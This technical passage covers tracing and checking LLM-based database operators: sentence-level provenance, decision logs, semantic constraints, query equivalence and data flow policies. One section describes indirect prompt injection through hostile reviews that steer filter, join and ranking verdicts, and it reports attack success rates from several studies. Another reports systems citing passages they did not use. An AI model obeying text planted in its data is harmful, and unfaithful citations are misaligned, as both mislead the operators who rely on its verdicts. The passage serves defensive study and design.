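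BLIP always returns a minimal selection if the model's answers are stable. Lin and colleagues also claim that the selection is strictly minimal for "weakly monotonic" tasks, where any selection that reproduces the answer can be extended to the full text one sentence at a time without losing the answer. But this condition isn't strong enough. Suppose that only the full text of four sentences and the selections {s₁}, {s₁, s₄}, {s₁, s₂, s₄} and {s₁, s₂, s₃} reproduce the answer. The task is weakly monotonic, because each selection can be extended in this way. Yet {s₁, s₂, s₃} is minimal, since removing any one sentence loses the answer, but not strictly minimal, since it contains the smaller solution {s₁}. The proof assumes that the path from {s₁} to the full text passes through {s₁, s₂, s₃}, which the definition doesn't require.

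The claim does hold for strongly monotonic tasks, in which every larger selection that contains a working one also works. Lin and colleagues tested three models on three datasets, drawing 100 random larger selections for each question. On average, 88% to 94% of these reproduced the answer, depending on the model. They report this as the share of strongly monotonic tasks, but the true share could be lower, because a task with even one failing selection is not strongly monotonic. For weak monotonicity, the figures were 97% to 99%. In practice, a failure usually gives the reader a sentence or two more than necessary.

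### How often cited sentences reproduce the answer

Two simpler approaches are to ask the model which sentences it used, or to search for sentences similar to the question and answer. Lin and colleagues tested both on 500 question-document pairs from each of five datasets, covering scientific papers, Wikipedia, contracts and medical research. They gave the selected sentences back to a model and counted how often its answer matched the original. The table gives the averages over the five datasets.

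| Source of the sentences | Share that reproduces the answer |
|---|---|
| Similarity search, 1% of the text | 0.16 |
| Similarity search, 5% | 0.37 |
| Similarity search, 10% | 0.63 |
| Citations by Gemini 2 Flash | 0.52 |
| Citations by GPT-4o mini | 0.65 |
| Citations by GPT-4o | 0.74 |
| BLIP | 1.00 |

BLIP gets a perfect score because it never returns a selection that has failed the test. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may cite better. A citation that fails the test can still be good enough for a person. For example, BLIP kept a sentence that mentioned Amazon because the model needed the company's name, but readers could tell from context which company "we" meant.

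Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that systems that search for passages and then answer from them sometimes cite passages they did not use. Such a system may write its answer first and then attach a passage that looks close enough. On questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven was unfaithful in this way. Agents trained with rewards for correct answers did no better on this measure than the model they started from, and one did slightly worse.

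*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) separates correct citations, whose source supports the claim, from faithful ones, whose source the model actually used. It argues that researchers have to look inside the model to establish faithfulness, because inputs and outputs alone are not enough. The same limit applies to verifiable provenance. Sentences 4 and 5 are enough for a yes, but when the model read all eight, it may have relied on the hole in the sleeping bag.

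### What tracing costs and who has used it

Removing sentences one by one from full scientific papers of about 9,000 tokens took over two hours per question and cost more than 100 times as much as answering the question. With the settings that Lin and colleagues recommend, BLIP cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as answering the question and returned between 3% and 11% of the text. It took eight to ten seconds on the longer documents and about four on the shorter ones, not counting the time to compute embeddings.

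Tracing probably costs relatively more for short texts. In the example with r₂, the eight calls contain 17 sentences, about twice the length of the review, and each call also repeats the instruction. Tracing every verdict in a query over 100,000 reviews would therefore more than double the bill. But BLIP can run after the query, so the retailer can trace only the verdicts that somebody questions, as long as the provider still offers the same model.

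The method came out of a project in which Lin and colleagues are working with journalists and lawyers to build a statewide database of police use of force from more than 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages. One task is to extract the names of the officers who used force from a 35-page file. The journalists often checked the model's answers by reading whole documents. An engineer's keyword search made checking seven times as fast, but it produced many false hits and missed relevant passages. BLIP instead gives the journalist a short passage from which the model extracts the same name when run again.

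In a user study, eight people compared extracts from four documents, one of them a police report. On average, they rated BLIP's extracts 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, against 3.1 for similarity search. They judged that BLIP's extracts contained the right amount of information in 82% of cases, against 21%. BLIP's lowest usefulness rating was 4.1, for the police report. One extract named a man as the involved and reporting officer but left it unclear whether he had used force. The study did not measure whether the extracts helped people catch more wrong answers, which is what the journalists need.

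### Wrong answers, averages and the answer no

A verifiable provenance reproduces wrong answers as reliably as correct ones. If the model wrongly accepts r₃, the review about smoke, BLIP will find the sentence about the smoking battery, and the model will accept it again. The reproduction test can't detect this mistake, but a person who reads the sentence can see that it mentions no flames.

A selection can also reproduce a correct answer for the wrong reason. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question about a paper's publication year. The title page supports the answer, but a reference list entry containing the same year also reproduces it. BLIP can therefore search for several minimal selections and let a person decide which support the answer. Finding five selections instead of one raised the cost from about 1.3 to 1.8 times that of the original question.

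Some questions have no useful small selection at all:

- **Averages.** The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, and the number 3 alone has the same average. If five reviews have these star ratings, BLIP could return the three-star review as the source of the average.
- **Upper limits.** For officers whom a file mentions "at most three times", one mention of each officer is enough to reproduce the answer. The reader still has to search the whole file for a fourth mention.
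- **Missing evidence.** A filter that answers no has found nothing in the text. Almost any harmless sentence reproduces a no, including "It arrived two days early". If the model wrongly rejects r₄, a minimal selection will not lead anyone to the sentence about the fire.

Lin and colleagues discuss the first two cases and warn against negation in general. The problem with a "no" answer follows from their definition, and is serious for databases because most rows fail a typical filter. Classical provenance has similar trouble with these operations. The original semirings cover only selection, projection, join and union, which is the starting point of *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011).

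BLIP also traces only one LLM call at a time, and Lin and colleagues leave chains of calls to future work. If a projection summarises a review and a filter then reads the summary, BLIP can find the sentence in the summary that decided the filter's answer. Finding which sentences of the review produced that sentence would take a second run, on the projection.

### From Ann's row to the sentences

Row-level provenance and verifiable provenance together can trace an answer through a whole plan. Suppose the retailer asks for the distinct customers who bought a product with a reported battery fire. Ann ordered the products reviewed in r₂ and r₄. The engine accepts reviews with a confidence of at least 0.8, rejects those below 0.2 and sends the rest to a strong judge, which answers correctly. It accepts r₂, which has a confidence of 0.90, and the judge accepts r₄, which has 0.30. JEVDB, the engine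 built around the decision model Jev, uses a similar rule.

```text
Output row   Ann  =  o₁₇·r₂·x₂  +  o₈₁·r₄·x₄

o₁₇ · r₂     Ann's order 17 and the review of that product
  x₂         cheap model, score 0.90, accepted
  support    "The battery started to hiss.
              Then flames came out of the side."

o₈₁ · r₄     Ann's order 81 and the review of that product
  x₄         cheap model, score 0.30, escalated; judge answered yes
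  support    "By morning the cell was ash.
              The shelf above it was charred."
```

To produce this trace, the database first computes the polynomial from the join, the filter and the removal of duplicates, then looks up the stored decisions x₂ and x₄. Finally, BLIP or a similar method finds the supporting sentences, which requires rerunning the model that made each decision. For x₂ this is the cheap model, and a selection of sentences counts as support if its score is again at least 0.8. For x₄ it is the judge, because the cheap model never accepted r₄.

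The trace also shows which results depend on a mistake, without another LLM call. If a person reads r₂ and overrules the model, setting x₂ to 0 leaves o₈₁·r₄·x₄, so Ann stays on the list. The correction removes only customers who bought the product r₂ is about and no other product with a reported fire.

Tracing back from the output can't explain why a customer is missing from it. The judge rejects r₃, so x₃ is 0, every product of variables that contains x₃ is 0, and the orders disappear from the result with their annotations. If a buyer of the item reviewed in r₃ asks why no warning came, the retailer can answer only if the engine also stored its rejections. These records matter most for serious mistakes. Under the simpler rule that accepts reviews with p ≥ 0.5, the engine would reject r₄ and lose 100 orders, and a buyer who had ordered nothing else would have no row in the result to trace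 back to r₄.

### What a decision record must contain

According to *TrajectoryDB* (2026), a database can record row-level provenance while the query runs, as Smoke does, or compute it on request by rewriting the query, as GProM does. The second method adds no overhead to the original query. With an LLM filter, however, computing provenance later means calling the model again, and the new verdict may differ from the one that produced the result. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) reports that JEVDB's model, Jev, changed 4 of 510 labels when a test repeated the same inputs. The engine therefore has to store the original verdicts.

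The table lists the fields a record needs, with the decision on r₄ as the example.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Input key | a hash of the review's text | connects 100 orders to one decision and reveals later edits to the review |
| Prompt | the instruction, the template around it and any other rows in the prompt | allows someone to repeat the call |
| Model version | exact versions of the cheap model and the judge | separates old verdicts from new ones after an update |
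| Settings | temperature, seed, reasoning level | explains differences between runs |
| Score and thresholds | 0.30, with limits of 0.2 and 0.8 | shows how close the decision was and why the engine escalated it |
| Verdict and deciding model | yes, by the judge | gives the value of x₄ and the model to rerun |
| Raw output and status | the judge's full reply, no error | distinguishes a no from a failed call |

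A hash is a short code that a program computes from a text. If the text changes, so does the hash. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that by default logs only hashes of each prompt and response, to keep as little data as possible. The retailer can use such a log to prove that a saved text is the original, but not to recover a deleted one. It therefore also has to keep the review's text, at least in the Reviews table, including the old version when a customer edits it.

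The model's name alone often isn't enough to identify which model produced an answer. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) used the name `gemini-flash-latest`, which pointed to Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026 and can point to another model later. The study recorded which model each such name pointed to. It also saved every LLM call, keyed by judge and prompt, so anyone can recompute its results without new calls. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a shared vocabulary for software logs, has separate fields for the requested model and the one that responded.

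Even complete records don't guarantee that a rerun gives the same output. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends storing fixed model and tokenizer versions, hashes of the templates, and the outputs. It says exact replay may also need deterministic operations, the history of batches and caches, and an image of the software environment. A customer of a hosted model can't collect most of that.

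Commercial warehouses don't all keep such records by default. According to Snowflake's *CORTEX_AI_FUNCTIONS_USAGE_HISTORY view*, its usage log covers tokens, credits, times, the function and the model, which is enough to check a bill but not a verdict. Databricks can save full requests and responses in what it calls inference tables, but its *Query foundation and embedding models* page states that these don't apply to batch jobs with `ai_query`. In BigQuery, Google Cloud's *The AI.GENERATE function* describes a function that returns the result, the model's full response and a status for every row. An analyst can save all three to a table, next to the prompt and the review's key:

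```sql
CREATE TABLE Decisions AS
SELECT product, text, prompt,
       CURRENT_TIMESTAMP() AS decided_at,
       AI.GENERATE(prompt) AS answer
FROM (SELECT product, text,
             CONCAT('Does this review report a battery fire? ',
                    'Answer yes or no: ', text) AS prompt
      FROM Reviews);
```

The query that returns the orders can then join this table and filter on the saved answer. Each order in the result can be traced to a saved answer, and the table also keeps the rejected reviews.

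## Checking model outputs during a query, including on hostile rows

A relational database can refuse bad data at the moment somebody writes it. The retailer declares the rules when creating a table:

```sql
CREATE TABLE Reviews (
  id       INTEGER PRIMARY KEY,
  product  TEXT NOT NULL,
  text     TEXT NOT NULL,
  stars    INTEGER CHECK (stars BETWEEN 1 AND 5)
);
```

These rules are integrity constraints. The database rejects a second review with the same id and any review with six stars, whichever program sends it, so every later query can rely on the rules.

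This matters more now that LLMs write SQL. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) tested models on writes governed by six constraints that the schema did not declare. When the prompt did not mention the constraints either, the SQL contained no check in any of 60 trials, not even for a duplicate key. When the prompt spelled out every constraint, 4 of 60 responses still had no check. The SQL for one constraint grew from 16 words to 153 on average, which leaves more room for mistakes.

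Integrity constraints cover only conditions that a computer can test exactly. If the retailer stores fire verdicts in a Boolean column, the database can guarantee that each value is true or false, but it will still accept a wrong "false" for r₄.

### Constraints on what the model returns

Lee, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Integrity Constraints*, propose rules that the engine checks against the outputs of semantic operators while the query runs. They developed the idea with Rhode Island Hospital, and their main example is a query that selects patients who probably have sepsis. The table applies their six classes of rule to the retailer's reviews.

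| Class | Example | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | the summary has fewer than 200 characters | code |
| Inclusion or exclusion | the summary names no person | code for fixed words, a model for meaning |
| Grounding | the quoted evidence occurs in the review | code for copied text, a model for summaries |
| Soundness | the verdict follows from the review | a model |
| Relevance | the quotation is about the defect | a model |
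| Assertion | the product is in the catalogue | whatever the user supplies |

In their notation, each line that starts with `|>` works on the result of the line before, and `p` marks a prompt:

```sql
FROM Reviews
|> WHERE AS fire_filter p'the {text} reports a battery fire'
     RETRY 1 IGNORE ON FAIL
|> EXTEND EXTRACTIVE p'copy what the {text} reports about the fire'
     AS evidence STRING
|> EXTEND ABSTRACTIVE p'summarise the {evidence}' AS summary STRING
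     RETRY 1 CONTINUE ON FAIL
|> ASSERT fire_filter SOUND
|> ASSERT summary GROUNDED
     AND summary EXCLUDES p'names of people'
     AND LENGTH(summary) < 200
|> JOIN Orders USING (product)
```

`RETRY 1` allows one more attempt after a violation. If the output fails again, `CONTINUE` keeps it, `IGNORE` drops the row, and `ABORT` stops the query. The summary derives from the evidence, so the grounding rule on the summary also applies to the evidence. The engine therefore compares the summary with the evidence and the evidence with the review.

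The optimizer moves each check to run directly after its operator and adds the check's rule to that operator's prompt. When an operator has several checks, the optimizer orders them by cost and by how many rows each one lets through. In this query the soundness check runs before the join, so it needs five model calls for Kim's five reviews instead of 150.

A reactive check tests a response after the model has finished it. If the test fails, the engine usually calls the model again with a message describing the violation, but that message can be misleading. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) examined nine LLMs prompted to return data in a fixed format. Some responses came inside a code fence, the marks that set off program code in a text, and the error message reported only that the text would not parse. Removing the fence made only 48% of these responses valid. The others had a further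 fault that the error message did not mention, so a retry based on that message might repeat it.

A proactive check acts while the model writes. In constrained decoding, the serving software blocks every next token that would break a given rule, so a filter can only output "yes" or "no". The same method can force the model to copy from the review, by allowing only tokens that continue some passage in it. Lee and colleagues recommend constrained decoding only for simple rules that the prompt also states, because otherwise the software may force the model to produce text to which it assigns very low probability.

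Their paper describes a design and reports no experiments. Evidence for one part of the design comes from *Evergreen* (Lee, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system, built with Snowflake, that checks the claims in a semantic aggregate. Suppose a summary of Kim's five reviews claims that most of them report a battery fire. An LLM translates the claim into a query, a model judges each review, and ordinary code checks whether more than half the verdicts are yes. The cheap model gives the first three reviews a yes. Three of five is already a majority, so the engine skips r₄ and r₅, confirms the claim and cites r₁, r₂ and r₃. The claim is true, since three of the five reviews do report a fire, but the citation of r₃ is wrong because that review does not report one.

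On 32 claims about restaurant reviews and customer-support messages, Evergreen reached an F1 of 0.94 with a strong LLM, and its optimizations cut the cost by a factor of 3.1. With a much weaker model it scored 0.87, while the best competing method scored 0.83 and cost seven times as much. These results concern grounding in aggregates and don't show how well a model can check a filter's outputs.

### When another model does the checking

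Lee and colleagues rate a check by its precision and recall in finding violations. A check that code decides scores 100% on both, but only for the exact condition it tests. For r₃, the evidence might be the sentence about the smoking battery. That sentence appears word for word in the review, so it passes the grounding check even though the verdict is wrong. Code can't check the verdict itself, because it is just a yes or no and there is nothing to compare it with.

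A model can check the verdict, but it may make the same mistakes as the model that gave it. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026) cites studies in which models from different providers made correlated errors and LLM judges preferred their own output. In one setting, judges' rate of confident errors rose from 1.5% to 7.9% when the wrong answers were elaborately written. This is a particular problem for soundness checks, in which the judge reads the reasoning the filter's model wrote to justify its verdict.

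An engine could instead compare verdicts with each other. A review that reports a battery fire also reports a safety problem, so if it passes the first condition and fails the second, at least one verdict is wrong. But the models that Tran-Truong and colleagues tested often broke such rules, so this check would raise many alarms without showing which verdict to change. A small trial can also make related conditions look more consistent than they are. The share of filters whose matches were almost all covered by an earlier filter fell from 28% on 500 documents to 11% on 2,000.

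### What retrying and dropping do to recall

Suppose 1,000 of 11,000 reviews report a fire. The filter finds 900 of these and wrongly accepts 200 others. A second model checks every verdict and flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. On a retry, the filter corrects half of the flagged wrong verdicts and makes a tenth of the flagged right ones wrong. These rates are invented to illustrate how the options differ.

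| Treatment of flagged rows | Fire reviews accepted | Other reviews accepted | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the verdict | 900 | 200 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Drop the row | 810 | 40 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Retry once and keep the new verdict | 931 | 218 | 0.93 | 0.81 |

Dropping flagged rows can never raise a filter's recall. A row the model answered "no" is already excluded from the result, and a correct "yes" is lost whenever the checker flags it by mistake. If the checker wrongly flags 10% of correct "yes" answers, a recall of 0.90 falls to 0.90 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.81.

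Retrying recovers 40 missed fires and loses nine that the filter had found. It also removes 80 false alarms and creates 98 new ones. The new false alarms come from the 9,800 reviews that the filter had correctly rejected, of which the checker flagged 980. For a rare condition, correct rejections make up most of the table, so even a small error rate on them can cancel the benefit. In this example, the retailer pays for 11,000 checks and 1,310 retries, gains three points of recall and loses about one point of precision.

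Stopping the query when a check fails makes sense only if the check is exact. If a model checking the verdicts wrongly flagged 0.1% of correct ones, the chance that 11,000 correct verdicts would all pass is about one in 60,000.

A join multiplies the loss from a dropped row. If the checker wrongly flags r₂ and the engine drops it, 40 orders disappear, just as when the call for r₂ fails and returns NULL. The query's recall falls from 0.30 to 2/142, or about 0.01. In an aggregation, `IGNORE` also drops the rows that depend on the failed one, so one bad row could remove a product's whole summary.

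The dropped rows may also differ from the rest. A 200-character limit would mainly remove reviews with long summaries, which may describe the worst accidents. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, the most common kind of failure came from limits set below the usual output length.

### Reviews that give the model instructions

Anyone can post a review, and it may contain a sentence meant for the model instead of shoppers. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses an LLM to check whether a CV meets the requirements. A candidate can hide text in the CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model may follow that instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker has no access to the system and only supplies data that it later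 reads.

SQL injection looks similar. If a web form pastes a customer's name directly into an SQL statement, a name that contains SQL syntax can change what the statement does. Programmers prevent this by sending the statement and the value separately:

```sql
SELECT * FROM Orders WHERE customer = ?
```

The database parses the statement with the question mark as a placeholder before it compares the customer's input with the column, so the input can't become part of the statement. Escaping also prevents this by marking the few characters that have a special meaning to the parser.

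An LLM has no such parser. The engine joins the instruction ℓ and the review t into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. No character is reserved for separating instructions from data, so there is nothing to escape. Developers can put tags around the review or train the model to prioritize the user's instruction. David C expects such methods to make attacks harder but never rule them out, and warns against lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can always reword the text.

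The most reliable defence is to keep the text away from the model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a design in which an LLM writes code and only that code handles the database's contents. A semantic operator can't use this design because its purpose is to have a model read the text. The retailer can limit the damage by giving the model no tools and accepting only "yes" or "no" as output.

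If a filter puts one review in each prompt, a hostile review can change only its own verdict. A competitor who wants to trigger a false fire warning could do that by lying in an ordinary review. Other operators give a hostile row more influence. A naive join shows the model that row next to every row of the other table, so in a join of 500 rows with 500 partners, one row could add 499 false pairs. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes how planted text can move a document up a ranking, whether the model compares two documents, picks the best of a few or orders a whole list. In an aggregation, a hostile row can change the summary of everyone else's reviews.

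Putting several rows into one prompt gives filters the same weakness. If Kim's five reviews share a prompt and r₅ contains hostile text that leads the model to answer "no" for all of them, the query returns no orders and none of the 142 buyers gets a warning. A domain check would not catch this, because five "no" answers are valid output. A soundness check would expose a model to the same hostile text. With ten reviews per prompt, 100 hostile reviews among 10,000 could affect up to 1,000 verdicts.

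### How often attacks succeed

No published study appears to have directly attacked a database's semantic operators. *Toward Real-World Table Agents* (2025), a survey of LLM systems that work with tables, notes that datasets in this field largely ignore security. The best available evidence comes from tests of shared prompts and AI agents.

In *Efficient but Vulnerable*, Yue and Yao (2025) put five questions into each prompt and added a hostile instruction to one of them. The 150 instructions they used were meant either to add unwanted content to every answer or to interfere with the reasoning. The attacks succeeded on 63% to 97% of questions on average, depending on the model. The reasoning attacks cut GPT-4o's accuracy on school maths problems from 92% to 25%. Prompts with ten questions were about as vulnerable as prompts with five.

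Yue and Yao also tested two defences. Telling the model to treat each question independently cut the attack's success rate to under 2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but did little for the smaller open models. A classifier that reads the model's internal state detected attacked prompts with about 95% accuracy, but customers of hosted models don't have access to that state. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025.

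Newer models resist fixed attacks much better. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web agents on 1,024 tasks. The original hostile texts succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, but when the attacker could revise the text up to 64 times in response to the agent's behaviour, the rate rose to 31% for Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5, and 79% to 95% for the other five.

The most relevant results for the retailer are for attacks that only alter the agent's answer, since a filter's verdict is an answer. Those attacks succeeded on 41% of tasks for Sonnet 5 and 81% for GPT-5.5, while attacks that had to change something in an application succeeded on 8% and 29%. Somebody who posts a review usually doesn't see the verdict and can't revise the text 64 times against the retailer's own system. But they could practise on the same commercial model if they guess which one the retailer uses.

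Upgrading the model doesn't always reduce successful attacks. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks compromised 19.6% of agent runs on average, but 26.3% for GPT-5 and only 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano. Added defences help more, but none stops every attack. *CounterSteer* (2026) compares several on three open models, using attacks that adapt to the defence. The best defence for each model reduced the attack success rate from 67% to 14% for gpt-oss-20b, from 73% to 19% for Qwen3-30B and from 38% to 25% for a Llama 3.1 model. PromptGuard-2, a filter that screens text for injected instructions, left the rates at 53%, 67% and 37%.

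### Data flow control

Another approach is to state in the database which rows may reach a prompt at all. Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, call this data flow control. Access control decides who may read a table. A data flow policy decides which input rows a result may derive from. To guard against prompt injection, they give every table a column called `sanitized`. It is false by default for rows that users or agents write, and becomes true after some cleaning procedure, such as a check by a person. The administrator then adds a policy for each table:

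```text
POLICY OVER Reviews
CONSTRAINT bool_and(sanitized)
ON FAIL KILL ROW
```

The policy removes every output row that derives from an unsanitized review. An agent can therefore write any query and paste the result into a prompt, because the database enforces the policy regardless of the agent's instructions.

The policy uses the provenance polynomials from the previous section. Ann's polynomial is o₁₇·r₂·x₂ + o₈₁·r₄·x₄, so a list of distinct customers includes her only if both r₂ and r₄ are sanitized, even though either review alone would justify the warning.

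A policy must not depend on the query plan. One plan may produce the formula a·b₁ + a·b₂ and another the equivalent a·(b₁ + b₂), but a rule that counted variable occurrences would get four for the first and three for the second. *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) therefore defines policies over the expanded products, which are the same in every plan.

The system by Summers and Wu rewrites the query so that it evaluates the policy as it runs. The database therefore doesn't have to compute the full provenance, which can slow a query by a factor of up to 10,000. The rewriting added almost no time to standard analytical queries on five database engines. In another test, 30% of 1,000 updates broke a rule about the order of processing steps. The system and GPT-5.2 both caught every violation, but the system was about 100 times as fast.

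The same language can require that stored results have a real source. If an agent writes the fire warnings into a table, this policy blocks warnings for invented orders:

```text
SOURCE REQUIRED Orders SINK Warnings
CONSTRAINT Orders.id = Warnings.order_id
ON FAIL KILL
```

This guarantee is exact, unlike a model's judgment that a text is grounded. But it covers only the link between rows, so a warning caused by the wrong verdict on r₃ would pass. A policy can also call an LLM, for example to decide whether a messy category means "meal". *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) points out that enforcement remains deterministic, but the LLM's answer can be wrong.

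These policies may not fully protect semantic operators, because a policy removes rows from a query's output, while a semantic filter reads its rows during the query. If a hostile review shares a prompt with nine others, it can change their verdicts before the policy deletes it from the result. Row-level provenance doesn't list the other rows in a prompt as sources, so those nine rows would appear unaffected. The retailer can avoid this by selecting the sanitized reviews in a separate query and running the filter on the result.

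Current policies also cover only one query at a time, and only queries without negation or recursion, so they do not cover the retailer's search for products that no review connects with a fire. If an agent copies a hostile review into another table, the copy starts out as unsanitized, which blocks the simplest way around a policy. Summers and colleagues leave open how to handle longer chains of queries and data that passes through other tools.

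The `sanitized` column is the weakest part of the scheme for text written by strangers. A pattern match can't recognise every instruction in plain language, a model that screens the reviews is open to the same attack, and 100,000 reviews are too many to read by hand. The policy keeps unsanitized reviews out of the prompt, so the retailer doesn't learn about any fires reported in them.

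## Proving and testing that two plans are equivalent

A query can return the wrong rows even if every model output passes its checks, because the optimizer may have rewritten the query incorrectly. Such errors long predate LLMs. For example, SQLite once failed to find the number −1 when a query asked for values that begin with a minus sign, because of a faulty index optimization.

Researchers guard against such bugs by proving or testing that two queries are equivalent. An equivalence prover uses algebra to show that the queries return the same rows on every possible database. A tester runs both on some databases and compares the results. Both methods assume that a condition has one fixed value for each row, which an LLM call doesn't guarantee.

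### Counting the copies of every row

Two queries are equivalent if every row appears equally often in both results, whatever the tables contain. A prover can't try every database, so it turns each query into a formula for the number of copies of a row t in the result. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bound to be Complete*, use formulas called U-expressions, which follow the structure of the query:

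| Part of the query | Copies of a row in the result |
|---|---|
| Table R | R(t), the number of copies of t in the table |
| Filter with condition p | f(t) × [p(t)], where [p(t)] is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise |
| Join of two subqueries | f₁(r) × f₂(s) × [r and s match], for the combined row (r, s) |
| UNION ALL | f₁(t) + f₂(t) |
| Projection onto column a | Σ f(u) × [u.a = t], summed over all rows u |

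These are the provenance polynomials of Green and colleagues with numbers in place of the row identifiers. With them, we can prove by hand that the database may push a filter below a join. Let F be the condition "reports a battery fire", r a review and o an order:

```text
Pushdown   ( Reviews(r) × [F(r.text)] ) × Orders(o) × [r.product = o.product]

Pull-up    ( Reviews(r) × Orders(o) × [r.product = o.product] ) × [F(r.text)]
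```

Both lines multiply the same four factors, so they are equal for every review and every order. The retailer's query returns only the order's columns, so both lines are summed over all reviews, and the sums are equal because their terms are equal.

Many pairs can't be proved equivalent by rearranging alone. Proving that `age > 18` and `age + 4 > 22` are equivalent, for example, requires some arithmetic. Provers use an SMT solver for this, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. The solver searches for a row on which the two formulas differ, and if no such row can exist, the queries are equivalent.

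Ding and colleagues give an example of two queries whose formulas differ for some row. The first query lists hotels with fewer than four stars, then appends all hotels that cost less than 500. The second lists only the hotels with fewer than four stars. Their formulas are hotel(t) × [stars < 4] + hotel(t) × [price < 500] and hotel(t) × [stars < 4], respectively, so any hotel that costs less than 500 is a counterexample to their equivalence.

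### What current provers can decide

No program can decide equivalence for all pairs of SQL queries. Some tools therefore look for proofs that hold for tables of any size, and leave the question open if they find none. Others look for a small database on which the queries differ. Finding one proves that the queries are not equivalent, but if the search fails, the queries could still differ on larger tables.

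Cosette, an early prover, required users to write queries in its own language and couldn't reason about the order of rows. The later QED accepts ordinary SQL. It rewrites both queries as sums of products and matches the terms using an SMT solver. In *Logos*, Ke, Li and Li (2027) compared Cosette and QED with a newer prover, SQLSolver, and with their own system, Logos. They tested 389 query pairs from optimizer tests, standard benchmarks and real applications, and gave each tool up to four hours per pair.

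| Prover | Pairs decided, of 389 | Pairs that depend on row order, of 104 | Median time per decided pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosette | 50 (12.9%) | 5 | 8.5 seconds |
| QED | 213 (54.8%) | 35 | 1.4 seconds |
| SQLSolver | 249 (64.0%) | 43 | 1.7 seconds |
| Logos | 338 (86.9%) | 76 | about an hour |

Logos is slow because an LLM writes a new proof for each pair of queries. Rocq, a proof assistant, then checks every step. Of the 53,565 drafts the LLM submitted, 50,841 did not compile. The failed drafts take time but can't lead to a false proof, as long as Logos has translated the queries correctly into its formal language.

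Ding and colleagues' tool, SQLution, looks for counterexamples instead. It limits the number of distinct rows in each table, which replaces the infinite sums in the formulas with short ones. Each row may still occur many times, so a table with two copies of one row is enough to distinguish `SELECT a FROM r` from `SELECT DISTINCT a FROM r`. Older tools can't do this with a limit of one row.

One test of SQLution used 997 pairs from Spider, a collection of English questions with SQL answers. Each pair consisted of an LLM's query and the reference answer. The test left out 37 pairs with ambiguous queries, for which SQL allows more than one result. In 271 pairs, the queries were not equivalent. SQLution found a counterexample for all of them, with at most four distinct rows per table for 269 pairs and at most ten for the other two. The strongest competitor, Polygon, found counterexamples for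 140. On 127 pairs from Spark SQL, SQLution refuted 110 and Polygon 84. SQLution couldn't handle the other 17, which use features such as window functions.

Logos can handle some of these open cases. If 21 users match a query that ends in `LIMIT 20` and has no ordering, the database may leave out any one of them, so there are 21 correct results. Logos represents all 21 results, and two queries are equivalent in Logos if they allow the same set of results.

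### From unknown functions to LLM conditions

The pushdown proof never used the meaning of F. A solver can treat F as an uninterpreted function, a symbol about which it knows only that equal inputs give equal outputs. This suggests that existing provers already cover semantic operators. The argument has four premises:

1. An LLM condition behaves like a function of the row.
2. A proof that holds for every function also holds for this one.
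3. The function is the same in both plans.
4. Equivalence is what the user needs.

Treating the condition as a function is a reasonable idealisation for a filter with one review per prompt. Even a call that always fails on a particular review can be modelled this way, because the function can return NULL for that review. Rankings and summaries fit less well. Provers treat an aggregate as a function of an unordered bag of rows, but an LLM reads the rows in some order and may write a different summary if that order changes.

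Ranking assumes consistent comparisons, but an unknown function may rank a above b, b above c and c above a. The pivot method that LOTUS uses then returns c as the best row if the engine starts from a, a if it starts from b, and b if it starts from c.

**Does a general proof cover it?** Yes, by plain logic, and the verdicts don't have to be right. Kim's theorem that a pointwise-deterministic policy gives the same answer in every plan has the same basis. However, many of the rewrites that save the most money are true only for particular functions, or not at all:

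| Rewrite | Before | After | Provable for every function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a filter past a join | [F(r)] × [r and s match] | [r and s match] × [F(r)] | yes |
| Swap two filters | [F(t)] × [G(t)] | [G(t)] × [F(t)] | yes |
| Merge two filters into one prompt | [F(t)] × [G(t)] | [H(t)] | no |
| Replace a join's yes-or-no questions with labelling | [F(r, s)] | [s is in G(r)] | no |
| Use a cheaper model | [F(t)] | [F′(t)] | no |
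| Check an SQL condition b first | [F(t)] | [b(t)] × [F(t)] | only if F rejects every row that fails b |

A solver can refute the equivalence of the merged prompt and the two separate prompts with one row where F = 1, G = 1 and H = 0. In practice the LLM may well answer "is valid and positive" consistently with its answers to the two separate questions, but algebra cannot establish this because it depends on the model.

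The equivalence in the last row of the table can sometimes be proved. In Qi and colleagues' example, the optimizer removes reviews whose text is "nan" before a filter for valid reviews. If the filter depends only on that column and is deterministic, a single call on the text "nan" shows whether removing those reviews is safe.

**Is it the same function in both plans?** Different calls can return different answers for the same text, so F needs a second input c that stands for everything else that affects the call:

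```text
Pushdown   Reviews(r) × [F(r.text, c₁)] × Orders(o) × [r.product = o.product]
Pull-up    Reviews(r) × Orders(o) × [r.product = o.product] × [F(r.text, c₂)]
```

The solver now finds a counterexample with one review and one order, in which F is 1 in the first call and 0 in the second. The same happens when an engine puts several reviews into one prompt, because c then includes the other reviews in the prompt, which depend on the plan. If the engine stores one verdict per text and uses it everywhere, F no longer depends on c and the proof works again.

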